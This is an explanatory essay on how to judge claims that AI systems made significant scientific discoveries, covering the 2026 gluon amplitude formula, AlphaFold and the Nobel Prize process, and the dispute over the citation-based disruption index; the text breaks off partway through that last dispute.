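# How to decide whether an AI system has made a significant scientific discovery

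## Four questions inside every claim of discovery

Scientific discovery means finding something true that nobody knew before and that matters, either to one field or to the world. Machines have contributed to it for decades. Adam, a laboratory robot of the 2000s, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them and ran the experiments. King (2026), one of its builders, counts it in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* as the first machine to discover new knowledge that way. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now get credit for new materials, drugs, hypotheses and proofs of famous conjectures, often on the day a company announces them. Somebody has to decide which of these are significant discoveries and how much of the credit belongs to the AI.

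Any claim that an AI system has made a significant discovery raises four questions. Correctness is whether the result holds. Novelty is whether anyone had already found it, published or not. Significance is how much the result matters, which is a separate question because a correct and new result can be trivial, like a sum nobody has computed before. Attribution is how much of the result comes from the AI system, how much from the people running it and how much from earlier work. The four answers can differ widely for a single result, as they do for a particle physics formula made public in February 2026.

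### The gluon formula

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a quantity called the scattering amplitude to calculate how likely a group of gluons is to scatter in a given way. Each gluon has a helicity, which is plus if its spin points along its direction of travel and minus if it points against it. In 1986 Parke and Taylor found a short formula for amplitudes with exactly two minus gluons at tree level, the first approximation, which uses only diagrams without closed loops. With only one minus gluon, the textbook value of the tree-level amplitude is zero.

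In the textbook argument that the amplitude is zero, each of the n gluons has a polarization vector, and a convenient choice of reference direction makes these vectors orthogonal to one another. Each vector must then pair with a momentum for the amplitude to be nonzero, but a tree diagram supplies at most n − 2 momenta. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, point out that this choice involves a division by zero when the gluons line up in a way they call half-collinear. A gluon's momentum splits into two spinors, and in this alignment one spinor of every gluon points the same way while the other stays free. With real momenta in ordinary spacetime, each spinor determines the other, so the alignment requires complex momenta or a mathematical spacetime with two time dimensions.

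The physicists worked out the amplitudes for three, four, five and six gluons by hand, and the last of these already had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, boiled the four expressions down to short products in one region, where a single minus gluon decays into n − 1 plus gluons. From those it guessed a formula for every n:

A(1…n) = the product, for m from 2 to n − 1, of ½ (sg[m, m+1] + sg[1, 2…m])

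Here sg is the sign, +1 or −1, of a bracket between the free spinors of two gluons or groups of gluons. Each factor is −1, 0 or 1, and so is the whole amplitude. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), an internal model then spent about 12 hours on the problem, reached the same formula and proved it. The proof shows that one ingredient of the general recursion is zero throughout the region, so the recursion reduces to a single term, which is the product above.

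The formula is correct. Besides the proof, Guevara and colleagues checked by hand that it solves the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard way of building large amplitudes out of smaller ones, and that it behaves as it must when one gluon's energy drops towards zero. Six months later Miller (2026), in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, took the nonzero amplitudes as established. (Miller was writing another paper with Guevara at the time, so this counts for less than a stranger's endorsement would.)

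Novelty is more mixed. The formula was new, but the discovery that these amplitudes need not vanish was less so. The particle physicist Vasily Sotnikov made this point in a comment under 4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (2026), a blog post by a physicist who used to work in the subfield. He wrote that people who calculate with complex momenta had reason to expect exceptions, because the three-gluon amplitude with a single minus exists for essentially the same reason. Guevara and colleagues cite a two-decade-old observation by Edward Witten about where such amplitudes occur. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, told OpenAI that he had run into these processes about fifteen years earlier. The blogger replied to Sotnikov that few people had thought the matter through, and that papers exist to tell colleagues what most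 of them don't know.

How much does the result matter? Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at Santa Barbara, called it "journal-level research" in a statement that OpenAI published with its announcement. Alex Lupsasca, a co-author who works for OpenAI, said in Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) that it was the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. In the same article, his co-author Andrew Strominger expected the specific findings to interest "the cognoscenti in some sub-field". The preprint leaves open what role these amplitudes play in the wider theory. One indication of uptake is Miller's review, which runs to more than a hundred pages, still goes through the proof that the amplitudes vanish in the general case, and puts the exception in a footnote to the introduction.

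There is broad agreement on who did what, but little on how much each contribution mattered. People noticed the loophole, chose the problem and worked out the small cases. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a roundup from a rival company, credits the physicists with knowing where to look and the model with recognising a pattern in structured symbols. But OpenAI and the physicists released neither prompts nor raw output, so 4gravitons could not tell whether the internal model chose the one region where the expressions become simple or a prompt pointed it there. Strominger thought the team might have found the trick on its own the next day, or never. The sequel, which OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) announced three weeks later, is better documented because Lupsasca posted a transcript of the chat behind it.

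### Whether a machine can discover anything

Some philosophers would say that AI cannot yet be credited with a discovery at all. In *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?*, Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025) argues that discovery is an achievement requiring competence in the field and some reflective grasp of that competence, which AI does not yet have. This view fits ordinary intuitions. The farmers who dug up pieces of China's Terracotta Army in 1974 made a very important find, but most people would not call it a scientific discovery. The palaeontologists who found *Tiktaalik* did make one, after working out where a fossil between fish and land animals ought to lie and searching for years.

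Duede and Friedman (2025), in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reply with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed a regular blip in the chart of a new radio telescope. She could not explain it and called it "scruff"; others later told her what it meant. Nobody wants to deny that she discovered the pulsar, so competence usually accompanies discovery but isn't essential to it. Duede and Friedman instead define a discoverer as whoever, or whatever, reveals or bridges a gap in knowledge.

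Duede and Friedman's main AI example is a rule for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. A language model wrote candidate rules as computer code, an automatic scorer ran them, and the best went back to the model for improvement, through roughly a million rounds. This produced a rule that nobody had considered, which packs bins tightly but not so tightly that useless slivers of space are left over. Duede and Friedman credit the AI system with the discovery because the people involved could not have made it alone. They don't credit a pocket calculator with discoveries, because it only speeds up what people could in principle already do.

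The gluon formula is hard to place on either side of that line. Some commentators said that ordinary algebra software could do the simplification, and 4gravitons agreed, provided the user had some skill. The guess at the general formula looks easy too, though hindsight bias (the tendency to see a result as more predictable once one knows it) makes that hard to judge. The proof does not look as easy. "Could not have got there alone" is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and not even Strominger could settle that for his own project.

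Duede and Friedman also address an objection they heard from working scientists, that a discoverer must have standing in a community and be able to give reasons and answer for the claim. They concede that present systems mostly lack this standing, but see no lasting reason to deny it to them. They don't go as far as supporting prizes for an AI or calling it a scientist. King's robot supposedly settled years ago whether a machine can make a discovery, but he still ranks people above machines at picking questions that are important rather than merely tractable. Someone judging a particular claim can leave the dispute over the word open, but still needs to find out how much the machine contributed, which is a question of fact about prompts, transcripts and earlier work.

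### Taste, and how to measure something like it

Correct results are easy to produce, and AI makes this easier. *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, points out that it takes little effort to combine well-known facts into a new one. Finding a result that is interesting and important is harder, and what a research community finds important depends partly on beauty and fashion, especially in the less applied branches of science and mathematics. The commentary also doubted that an AI would soon produce an indisputable breakthrough. That doubt now looks mistaken, since an AI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics the following year, but the argument about what makes a result important does not depend on it.

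Significance is partly a matter of taste, but a result also matters if other people build on it, and that takes time to show. By 4gravitons' account, it took ten years for a few people to start building on the Parke–Taylor formula, and another ten for the leading figures to pay attention. A subfield grew out of it, but anyone judging its significance in 1987 would have been guessing.

One way round this is to name the important problem before anyone solves it. The same blogger did so later in 2026, dismissing the AI results in the subfield so far as "student-level" and listing calculations that would impress, including a six-particle amplitude to nine loops. People at Anthropic read the post and solved one of the listed problems for about $1,000. 4gravitons' *It Got to My Field* calls the result a significant next step in a research programme, reached by a known recipe and far easier than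 a Millennium problem. Anthropic paid the blogger to write about it, as the post discloses. Listing the problem in advance made it clear that the AI had met the challenge, but how impressive that was remained a matter of judgement. The blogger had expected the problem to need a new technique because there wouldn't be enough computing power to solve it otherwise, but it didn't need one.

Two terms from measurement theory help to separate these difficulties. Reliability is how far independent judges, or repeated measurements, agree. Validity is how far a measure tracks what it is meant to measure. Expert opinion of the gluon paper was not very reliable, since 4gravitons and Krys read the same incomplete preprint and judged the work differently. 4gravitons thought the internal model had done roughly what an unusually bright student could contribute in several months. In *On theoretical physics,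 AI and human creativity*, Krys, who has a doctorate in exactly these calculations, put the chance of producing the proof without strong help at under 5% and called the episode a personal "Move 37", after the move with which the program AlphaGo astonished Go players in 2016.

Low reliability limits validity. In the standard model of measurement, where judges err independently, the correlation between one judge's scores and true merit cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between two judges' scores. If two referees' scores correlate at 0.25, either referee's scores correlate with merit at 0.5 at most. Averaging the scores of four such referees raises the limit to about 0.76. Averaging does not correct for a fashion that all four share, which is RAND's worry, and a shared fashion would make their scores look highly reliable.

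### What a formal proof settles

At the other extreme is the formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. The checker gives the same verdict each time it runs, so its reliability is practically perfect. Its validity as a test of correctness is nearly as high, because if the checker accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, and the verdict doesn't depend on a referee who may be tired or deferential.

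A proof checker certifies the statement as someone typed it in. It does not establish whether that statement matches the result a company or team has announced, whether the theorem had already been published, whether it is important, or who supplied the idea. Li (2026) gives the general rule in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*: "validation does not determine claim level". If a candidate passes a check, researchers can claim that it meets the stated constraints, but any larger claim needs its own evidence.

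OpenAI's announcement used the phrase "formal proof" for the gluon formula, but the preprint contains an ordinary derivation, checked by people, and mentions no proof checker. A Lean proof would have certified that the product formula solves the recursion in the chosen region. It would not have helped settle the arguments people were having, which were all about novelty, significance and attribution.

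### When significant claims are rare

Even a good test of significance runs into arithmetic. Suppose that 1 claim in 100 is significant, and that a test passes 90% of the significant claims and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 claims, 100 are significant and 90 of those pass. Of the other 9,900, 495 pass. So 585 claims get through and 90 of them deserve to, which is about 15%. In the form of Bayes' rule:

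P(significant, given a pass) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

The share of passing claims that are significant is low because the test also passes 5% of the insignificant ones. Catching every significant claim would raise that share to only 17%, whereas cutting the 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. The proportion of significant claims among those tested matters just as much. If 1 claim in 10 were significant, two thirds of the passing claims would be significant; at 1 in 1,000, fewer than 2 in 100 would be. If AI multiplies correct but minor results faster than important ones, referees applying the same standards will be wrong more often when they say yes.

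A second test of the same quality would bring the share of passes that are genuine to about 77%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Two experts who have both read the same excited announcement do not count as two independent tests. A fail on the original test is very reliable, since only 10 of the 9,415 claims that fail are significant.

So the same test can suit one user and fail another. A laboratory choosing which AI-generated leads to follow up may be happy with a 15% hit rate if each follow-up is cheap. That rate would be unacceptable to a prize committee, which also has to settle attribution because prizes normally go to people. Funders deciding whether to pay for computing or for doctoral students care about attribution too, but can tolerate some error about any single result. Forecasters must write a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for what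 evidence will settle the question, and follow it even if it conflicts with common sense. Governments mostly want to know what the systems can do, and for them the more serious mistake may be missing a discovery. King warns that AI scientists could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions, and a ministry that waits until every specialist agrees that a capability is real may learn of it late.

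## AlphaFold and the record of the Nobel Prize

Most people treat the Nobel Prize as the final word on whether a discovery matters, and in October 2024 two people shared one for building AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold comes from Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London. A contest among specialists had established that AlphaFold worked before the prize committee considered how much it mattered.

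### A contest with hidden answers

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the sequence cheaply, but working out the shape by experiment can take months or years. Because the sequence specifies the shape, a computer should be able to predict one from the other, and researchers had been trying to do this since the 1970s. Several groups reported success around 1990. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) recounts that some of them may have been "postdicting", or predicting shapes they already knew. Postdicting is a form of leakage, which means that the information given to the predictor includes the answer.

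In 1994 the biologist John Moult and colleagues set up a contest to prevent this, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved or are about to solve but have not released. Competitors receive only the sequences and have three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures, knowing each team only by a number.

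The main score, GDT-TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the real one and measures how far each amino acid's central carbon atom is from where it should be:

GDT-TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, and P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8. A model with 80% of its atoms within 1 ångström, 92% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 92.5. As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues, who served as assessors, say that a score of 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 95 a model is as good as one built from experimental data.

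AlphaFold first entered in 2018 and came top, but it had the best model for only about a third of the targets. A redesigned version entered in 2020 and had a median score of 92.4. According to DeepMind (2020), Moult informally put the level of laboratory methods at around 90. On the hardest targets, the new version usually scored above 80, while the next best entries scored below 60. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported that the typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The runner-up's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

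In August 2020, when the assessors knew the entrant only as group 427, one of them remarked that it was either close to solving the problem or cheating. Lupas's laboratory could check, because for almost a decade it had held X-ray data on a membrane protein from a microbe without being able to determine the structure. Such data record the brightness of the scattered beams but not their phase, which researchers can estimate from a model that is already nearly right. Group 427's model was accurate enough to solve the structure readily, but the other teams' models were not. This is stronger evidence than any score, because nobody knew the structure beforehand, so it could not have been leaked.

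CASP settled a limited claim. In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the contest's organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), called the results a solution to the classical folding problem, "at least for" single proteins. AlphaFold did not show in 2020 how a chain reaches its shape or how that shape changes when the protein meets a partner. The contest also produced a sign of significance that is hard to fake, because competitors who wanted to win adopted a rival's tool. By the sixteenth round, the large majority of methods, including most of the successful ones, used some version of AlphaFold (Kryshtafovych, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*).

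### Whom the Academy named

In 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins by computer. The other half went jointly to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, "for protein structure prediction". In *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024), the Academy pointed to AlphaFold's predictions for virtually all of the 200 million proteins that researchers have identified, and to its more than two million users in 190 countries.

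The Academy rewarded people for making an instrument, AlphaFold. Each predicted shape was new when AlphaFold produced it, and the program might count as its discoverer on Duede and Friedman's definition, which credits whoever or whatever bridges a gap in knowledge. The Academy did not have to decide whether it was, because Alfred Nobel's will allows the chemistry prize for an "improvement" as well as a discovery, and a method that saves laboratories years of work is plainly an improvement. The physics prize of the same year went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for ideas underlying machine learning. *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, in Scientific American, describes both awards as being for the science behind AI systems rather than for science done by one.

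The prize can name at most three people, so it also gave only a rough record of who contributed. The 2021 paper has 34 authors, and the Academy named two of them. AlphaFold learned from a public archive of structures that experimenters had built up over decades, at a cost that Lupas and colleagues put at many billions of dollars. It also drew on an older idea, that two amino acids that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein. After the 2018 contest, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi had proposed one important element, training the whole network at once on the final structure.

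### How the committee reaches a decision

Each September the chemistry committee sends out about 3,000 invitations to nominate and receives 400 to 500 names, most of them already on file, according to Uppsala University's *It must be a game-changer* (2025), an interview with the committee member Johan Åqvist. Nobody can nominate themselves. The committee uses the nominations mainly to find topics, according to another member, Pernilla Wittung-Stafshede, in Rice News' *Rice’s Wittung-Stafshede discusses role with Nobel committee for chemistry*. For each topic it collects 10 to 20 confidential expert reports, usually over several years, before it considers proposing a prize. The committee then recommends a winner, and the Academy votes in early October, a few hours before the announcement.

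The Nobel Foundation's statutes rule out appeals, bar the minutes from recording dissent, and keep the papers closed for at least 50 years. Historians will have to wait until at least 2074 to learn what the experts wrote about AlphaFold, or whether anyone objected. Wittung-Stafshede defends the secrecy as a way of getting honest opinions, which it may well be. But it also prevents outsiders from measuring how reliable the decision was, because they can't tell whether the referees agreed.

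The statutes forbid dividing a prize among more than three people or giving one for the work of someone who has died. In 2011 the medicine prize went to Ralph Steinman, who had died three days before the announcement. The committee knew that he was ill but could not keep asking about him without revealing the secret, according to National Geographic's *The Nobel Prize’s secretive process and peculiar past* (2017). The limit of three has mattered more as research teams have grown, and by 2024 about a third of all physics prizes had gone to three people. Åqvist says the hardest questions include "who did what, and when". If the committee can't answer them, the topic may never get a prize, however important the discovery.

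The statutes let each awarding body decide whether an institution may win, but by the Nobel Foundation's count, all 30 awards to organisations up to 2023 were Peace Prizes. The rules do not provide for giving a prize to a machine. A committee that wanted to honour a discovery made by an AI system would have to choose up to three people closely connected with it, or honour different work.

The standard for how good a discovery must be is looser than these rules. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the chemistry committee, told Scientific American that a Nobel discovery must be useful, have a rich impact and open a door to further understanding. Åqvist's shorthand is that it must be a "game-changer". AlphaFold easily meets Nordén's first two conditions. The third is open to argument, because the program predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the chain folds into it. Lupas and colleagues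 dismiss as semantics the objection that a solution requires understanding, and the Academy evidently did not see it as a reason to withhold the prize. Two people could apply these standards and reach different answers, so they would not work as a resolution criterion.

### What a century of awards looks like

Nobel wanted the prizes to go to work of "the preceding year". The Foundation interprets this as allowing prizes for older work whose importance has only recently become clear. Wittung-Stafshede says most discoveries are 10 to 20 years old when they win, though some are older. The 2026 chemistry prize went to Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai for reactions that favour one of two mirror-image molecules. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026) traces their work to steps in 1986, 1995 and 2003. Kagan, who took the 1986 step, was 95 when the Academy announced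 the award.

*Growing time lag threatens Nobels* (2014), a letter to Nature by the physicist Santo Fortunato, compared the date of each prize with the date of the discovery behind it. Before 1940, 11% of physics prizes, 15% of chemistry prizes and 24% of medicine prizes came more than 20 years after the discovery. From 1985 on, the shares were 60%, 52% and 45%. Fortunato warned that if the trend held, the average laureate would be older than normal life expectancy by the end of the century. The figures don't show why the wait has grown. More good work may be competing for the same few prizes, or recent decades may have produced fewer obvious winners. The second explanation is part of a wider dispute about whether science is slowing down.

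The long wait helps keep mistakes out. The best-known mistake is the 1926 medicine prize, which went to the Danish pathologist Johannes Fibiger. He had reported that rats developed stomach cancer after eating cockroaches infested with a parasitic worm. In 1952 two American researchers, Claude Hitchcock and E. T. Bell, repeated the work and traced the growths largely to a lack of vitamin A in the rats' diet. The growths were probably not cancer. The prize givers had hesitated for a year over the award, and they passed over Katsusaburo Yamagiwa, who had produced real tumours by painting coal tar on rabbits' ears.

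Enrico Fermi's 1938 physics prize rested partly on supposed new elements heavier than uranium, which turned out to be fragments of split uranium atoms. The 1949 medicine prize to Egas Moniz, for the brain operation later called lobotomy, is regretted because of the harm the operation did. These two awards and Fibiger's make 3 doubtful ones among the 346 science prizes given up to 2023, or under 1%. That figure covers only errors that somebody has noticed. It is also a better measure of correctness than of significance, because a prize makes work famous, and it's then hard to tell how much the work would have mattered without the prize.

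Important work that never won is much easier to find. Oswald Avery and two colleagues showed in 1944 that DNA carries hereditary information in bacteria, and Avery died in 1955 without a prize. Otto Hahn alone received the 1944 chemistry prize for nuclear fission, although Lise Meitner had worked with him for decades and had helped to explain his results. The committee papers were closed to outsiders for half a century. After they opened, the historians Elisabeth Crawford, Ruth Lewin Sime and Mark Walker used them for *A Nobel Tale of Postwar Injustice* (1997), which attributes Meitner's exclusion to disciplinary bias, haste and ignorance of her part in the work, among other causes.

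The Nobel record also leaves out whole fields. *Work honored by Nobel prizes clusters heavily in a few scientific fields* (Ioannidis, Cristea and Boyack, 2020) mapped the key papers behind 69 science prizes awarded from 1995 to 2017 across 114 fields. Five fields, including particle physics and cell biology, accounted for more than half of the prizes. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem is not eligible.

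### Kitano's target

In 2016 Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who runs Sony's AI research company, proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to build AI systems by 2050 that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2024), Kitano said such a system would have to analyse data, form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and draw conclusions, all without help. The first stage is to automate and connect laboratories. Machines that began as assistants would then gradually get more freedom to choose their own work.

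Researchers disagree about how soon this might happen. Ross King helps organise the challenge, and his yeast robot Adam was an early attempt at this kind of science. In October 2025 he told Scientific American that success was almost certain but might take 10 years or 50. Sam Rodriques, who heads the research laboratory FutureHouse, said it would happen by 2030. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI was more doubtful, because his team had tested 57 AI agents and found that they completed about 70% of individual research tasks but only 1% of whole projects from idea to report. Those results are for 2025 agents, and such figures go out of date quickly.

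AlphaFold meets only one of the challenge's two requirements. Its results won a Nobel Prize, but the discovery was not "fully or highly" autonomous, because people chose the problem, designed the network and assembled the training data. A later system could meet only the autonomy requirement, by working alone but finding something nobody needs.

Kitano's wording also leaves open who decides whether a discovery is "worthy". If the Academy decides, its verdict on a discovery made in 2050 would probably come between 2060 and 2070, and its reasons would stay secret until at least the 2110s. If anyone else decides, the Nobel Prize is only a standard of comparison. Anyone writing a forecasting question about Nobel Prizes for AI discoveries faces the same choice.

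### The prize as a test

The prize is useful as a test partly because it is hard to game. Candidates can't apply, and the committee pays little attention to the reasons nominators give. Publicity can still help a little, since Åqvist admits that scientific fashion influences the nominations. But he also says that the most famous researcher isn't always the first, and Wittung-Stafshede says the same of the most cited paper. This suggests that the committee looks beyond reputation.

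The lack of a Nobel Prize is almost no evidence that a discovery is insignificant, and nearly all discoveries, whether by people or machines, lack one. Of the 10,000 claims in the previous section, 100 are significant. Suppose that 5 of those 100 eventually win a Nobel Prize, and that only 1 in 100,000 insignificant claims does. (Both rates are guesses, and the first is probably generous.) Then a claim that wins has about a 98% probability of being significant. A claim that doesn't win has a 0.95% probability, compared with 1% before taking prizes into account.

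None of the six science Nobel prizes awarded in 2025 and 2026 had AI in the citation. The 2025 prizes went to work on the immune system (medicine), quantum tunnelling (physics) and porous materials called metal-organic frameworks (chemistry), according to DW's *2025 Nobel Prize winners* (2025). The 2026 prizes went to a way of studying the brain with light (medicine), work on neutrinos (physics) and work on mirror-image molecules (chemistry), according to ABC News' *Nobel Prize in chemistry awarded for research solving 'mirror image' mystery* (2026). This record should be read cautiously, because if the usual delay of 10 to 20 years applies, prizes for AI discoveries made in 2025 and 2026 would not be due before the mid-2030s.

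Newer prizes are awarded sooner, but they also go to people. In November 2026, four researchers won the first Nature Awards prize for AI-enabled discovery, run with the consultancy BCG. They include Michael Skinnider of Princeton, who uses AI to identify unknown molecules in the human body. Each winner receives $10,000 towards further research (Feng, 2026, *四位科学家获首届“AI赋能科学发现奖”*). The award recognises responsible use of AI on social problems, so it isn't meant to identify the most important discovery.

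The Nobel Prize for AlphaFold came three years after its main paper, which is evidence that the prize is not always too slow to be useful. Wittung-Stafshede called this speed an exception and attributed it to the work's immediate impact. It probably also helped that biologists had agreed for half a century that the problem was important, that CASP had been measuring progress on it since 1994, and that independent assessors had confirmed the result before DeepMind published the method. By 2024 the committee mainly had to decide who deserved the credit. An AI discovery that answers a famous question and passes a blind test might be recognized as quickly, but the importance of the gluon formula, which nobody had been waiting for, would take longer to establish.

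Even this quick award came late for most purposes. The CASP results had shown by December 2020 that AI could do important work in biology, and a government that waited for the Nobel Prize would have lost almost four years.

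## The disruption index and the claim that science is slowing

A Nobel committee can consider a few hundred candidates a year, while scientists publish millions of papers. People who want to sort through all of them usually count citations, the references a paper receives from later papers. Important work should attract more citations, and a database can count them in seconds. But the count alone doesn't show whether a paper with 500 citations overturned its field or refined a method that everybody was already using.

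The disruption index is a formula that uses citations to distinguish papers that displace earlier work from papers that build on it. In 2023 three researchers used it to argue that science has grown steadily less disruptive since 1945, and in late 2026 they and their critics still disagreed about whether that is true. The dispute has also shown how the formula behaves on individual papers, which matters more for judging an AI discovery by its citations.

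### Counting who cites what

Funk and Owen-Smith (2017), in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, designed the index for patents. They wanted to know whether universities with close commercial ties produce different kinds of inventions from universities with more federal research money. Citation counts could not distinguish them, because both kinds of support were associated with heavily cited patents. So they looked at whether patents citing an invention also cited the work it grew out of. Later inventors should stop citing that earlier work if the invention breaks with it, but cite both if the invention improves on it. On this measure, federal money was associated with inventions that broke with the past, and commercial ties with inventions that built on it.

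For papers as for patents, the formula is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, b is the number that cite the work and at least one of its references, and c is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the work itself. The score runs from −1, when everybody who cites the work also cites its sources, to 1, when nobody cites the sources any more. Studies usually count citations over the five years after publication.

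A paper with a = 10, b = 5 and c = 20 scores 5/35, or 0.14, which is mildly disruptive. Suppose it had omitted half of its references. Three of the five papers in b shared only omitted references with it, so they move to a. Fifteen of the twenty papers in c cited only omitted references, so they drop out. With a = 13, b = 2 and c = 5, the score is 11/20, or 0.55. The score almost quadruples even though the research and its readers are the same.

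The index also ignores how many citations a work receives. If only one later paper cites a work, and no later paper cites that work's references, the work gets the maximum score of 1. Funk and Owen-Smith acknowledged this and offered a second version that multiplies the score by the number of citations. That version distinguishes obscure work from famous work, but it does not solve the problem of missing references.

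The problem is less serious with patents, because the law gives applicants reasons to cite accurately. A US applicant who lists irrelevant earlier work weakens the patent, and one who hides relevant earlier work may lose it. Scientists face no such penalty for the references in their papers, so when Wu, Wang and Evans applied the index to papers in 2019, its inputs were less reliable.

### The decline

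Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, scored 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. The average paper's score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. The average score of patents for drugs and medical devices fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. The steepest falls came early, and every broad field showed the same pattern. Park and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that each field runs out of easy discoveries, since fields would be unlikely to run out at the same time.

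"Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" also looks for the decline in the wording of titles. Verbs such as "produce", "determine" and "measure" were common in the 1950s, and by 2010 "improve", "enhance" and "associate" had replaced them. Pairs of words that had never appeared together in a title made up a shrinking proportion of all pairs. The variety of words also fell, but this is weak evidence, because the proportion of distinct words in any collection of text drops automatically as the collection grows.

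They also found that the number of highly disruptive papers barely changed over the whole period, though this received much less attention than the decline. As measured by the index, then, science was producing about as many breaks with the past as before, among far more ordinary papers. Whether that counts as slowing depends on whether one cares about the number of breakthroughs or the number per paper.

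Critics and defenders of the paper both count more than 300 news reports about it, and it was mentioned in Congressional hearings and in the Trump administration's policy paper on restructuring American research funding. Other researchers later used the index in a *Science* article that found disruptiveness falling with a scientist's age and linked the fall to the end of compulsory retirement. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) criticizes that article.

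### Papers without references

If a paper has no references, b and c are both zero, so the formula reduces to a/a and the paper scores exactly 1 once anybody cites it.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that the 2023 graphs showed no papers with the highest disruption score. A bug in the plotting software had silently dropped 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with that score, while the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues excluded these works, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank a good deal for patents.

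Most of these works did have references, but the databases had lost them. Web of Science, the commercial database behind the 2023 results on papers, does not let users share its data, so Holst and colleagues used a free one called SciSciNet. There, 97% of the papers that scored 1 had no recorded references. They drew 100 of these papers at random, and 100 similar patents, and opened the original documents. They found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents cited earlier work.

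Databases are missing references more often for old papers than for new ones, and that alone can make the average disruption index decline. Suppose that every paper truly scores 0.02, but a paper whose references are missing scores 1. If a database has lost the references of 10% of the papers from an early year and 2% of those from a later year, the average falls from 0.118 to 0.040. This drop of two thirds comes entirely from better record-keeping.

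Holst and colleagues ran two further checks. They first took Park and colleagues' regression, a statistical model that estimates the trend while allowing for changes such as longer reference lists, and added a variable for whether the database lists any references for the paper. This raised the share of the variation in scores that the model explained from 15% to 95%, so in that database, at least, the index mostly reflected whether references were missing. They then shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number that each paper gave and received, and the shuffled network showed nearly the same decline as the real one.

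Even with perfect records, growing reference lists would distort the scores. A new paper that cites a given work is now more likely to cite one of that work's sources as well, which moves the new paper from a to b. The number of papers in c also rises. Suppose the paper with a score of 0.14 had appeared in a later decade, with the same 15 citing papers but longer reference lists in all papers. It might then have a = 7, b = 8 and c = 60, and a score of −0.01. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, conclude that scores from different periods are not comparable. Self-citation also lowers scores, because a scientist's new papers fall into group b when each one cites all her recent work.

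Petersen and colleagues recommend adjusting the disruption index for the length of reference lists, but *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points to a difficulty. A paper may have a short list because its work is so new that there is little to cite, and adjusting for length then removes part of what the index is supposed to detect. If lists have grown because searching the literature has become easier, not adjusting leaves the bias in. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the citation data do not show how much each contributes.

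### Where the dispute stands

Nature published the critique on 12 August 2026, almost three years after Holst and colleagues submitted it. Its title was now milder, with the claim that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline. Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) replied in the journal the same day. They had made their case at greater length in a preprint, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025).

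They mainly argue that the decline in disruptiveness remains after the critics' own corrections. In SciSciNet data, excluding papers without references, they found that the average paper's disruptiveness dropped by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. For comparison, the share of women on research teams rose by 13.6 points on the same measure. With the critics' regression, a paper's predicted disruption score fell by 0.082.

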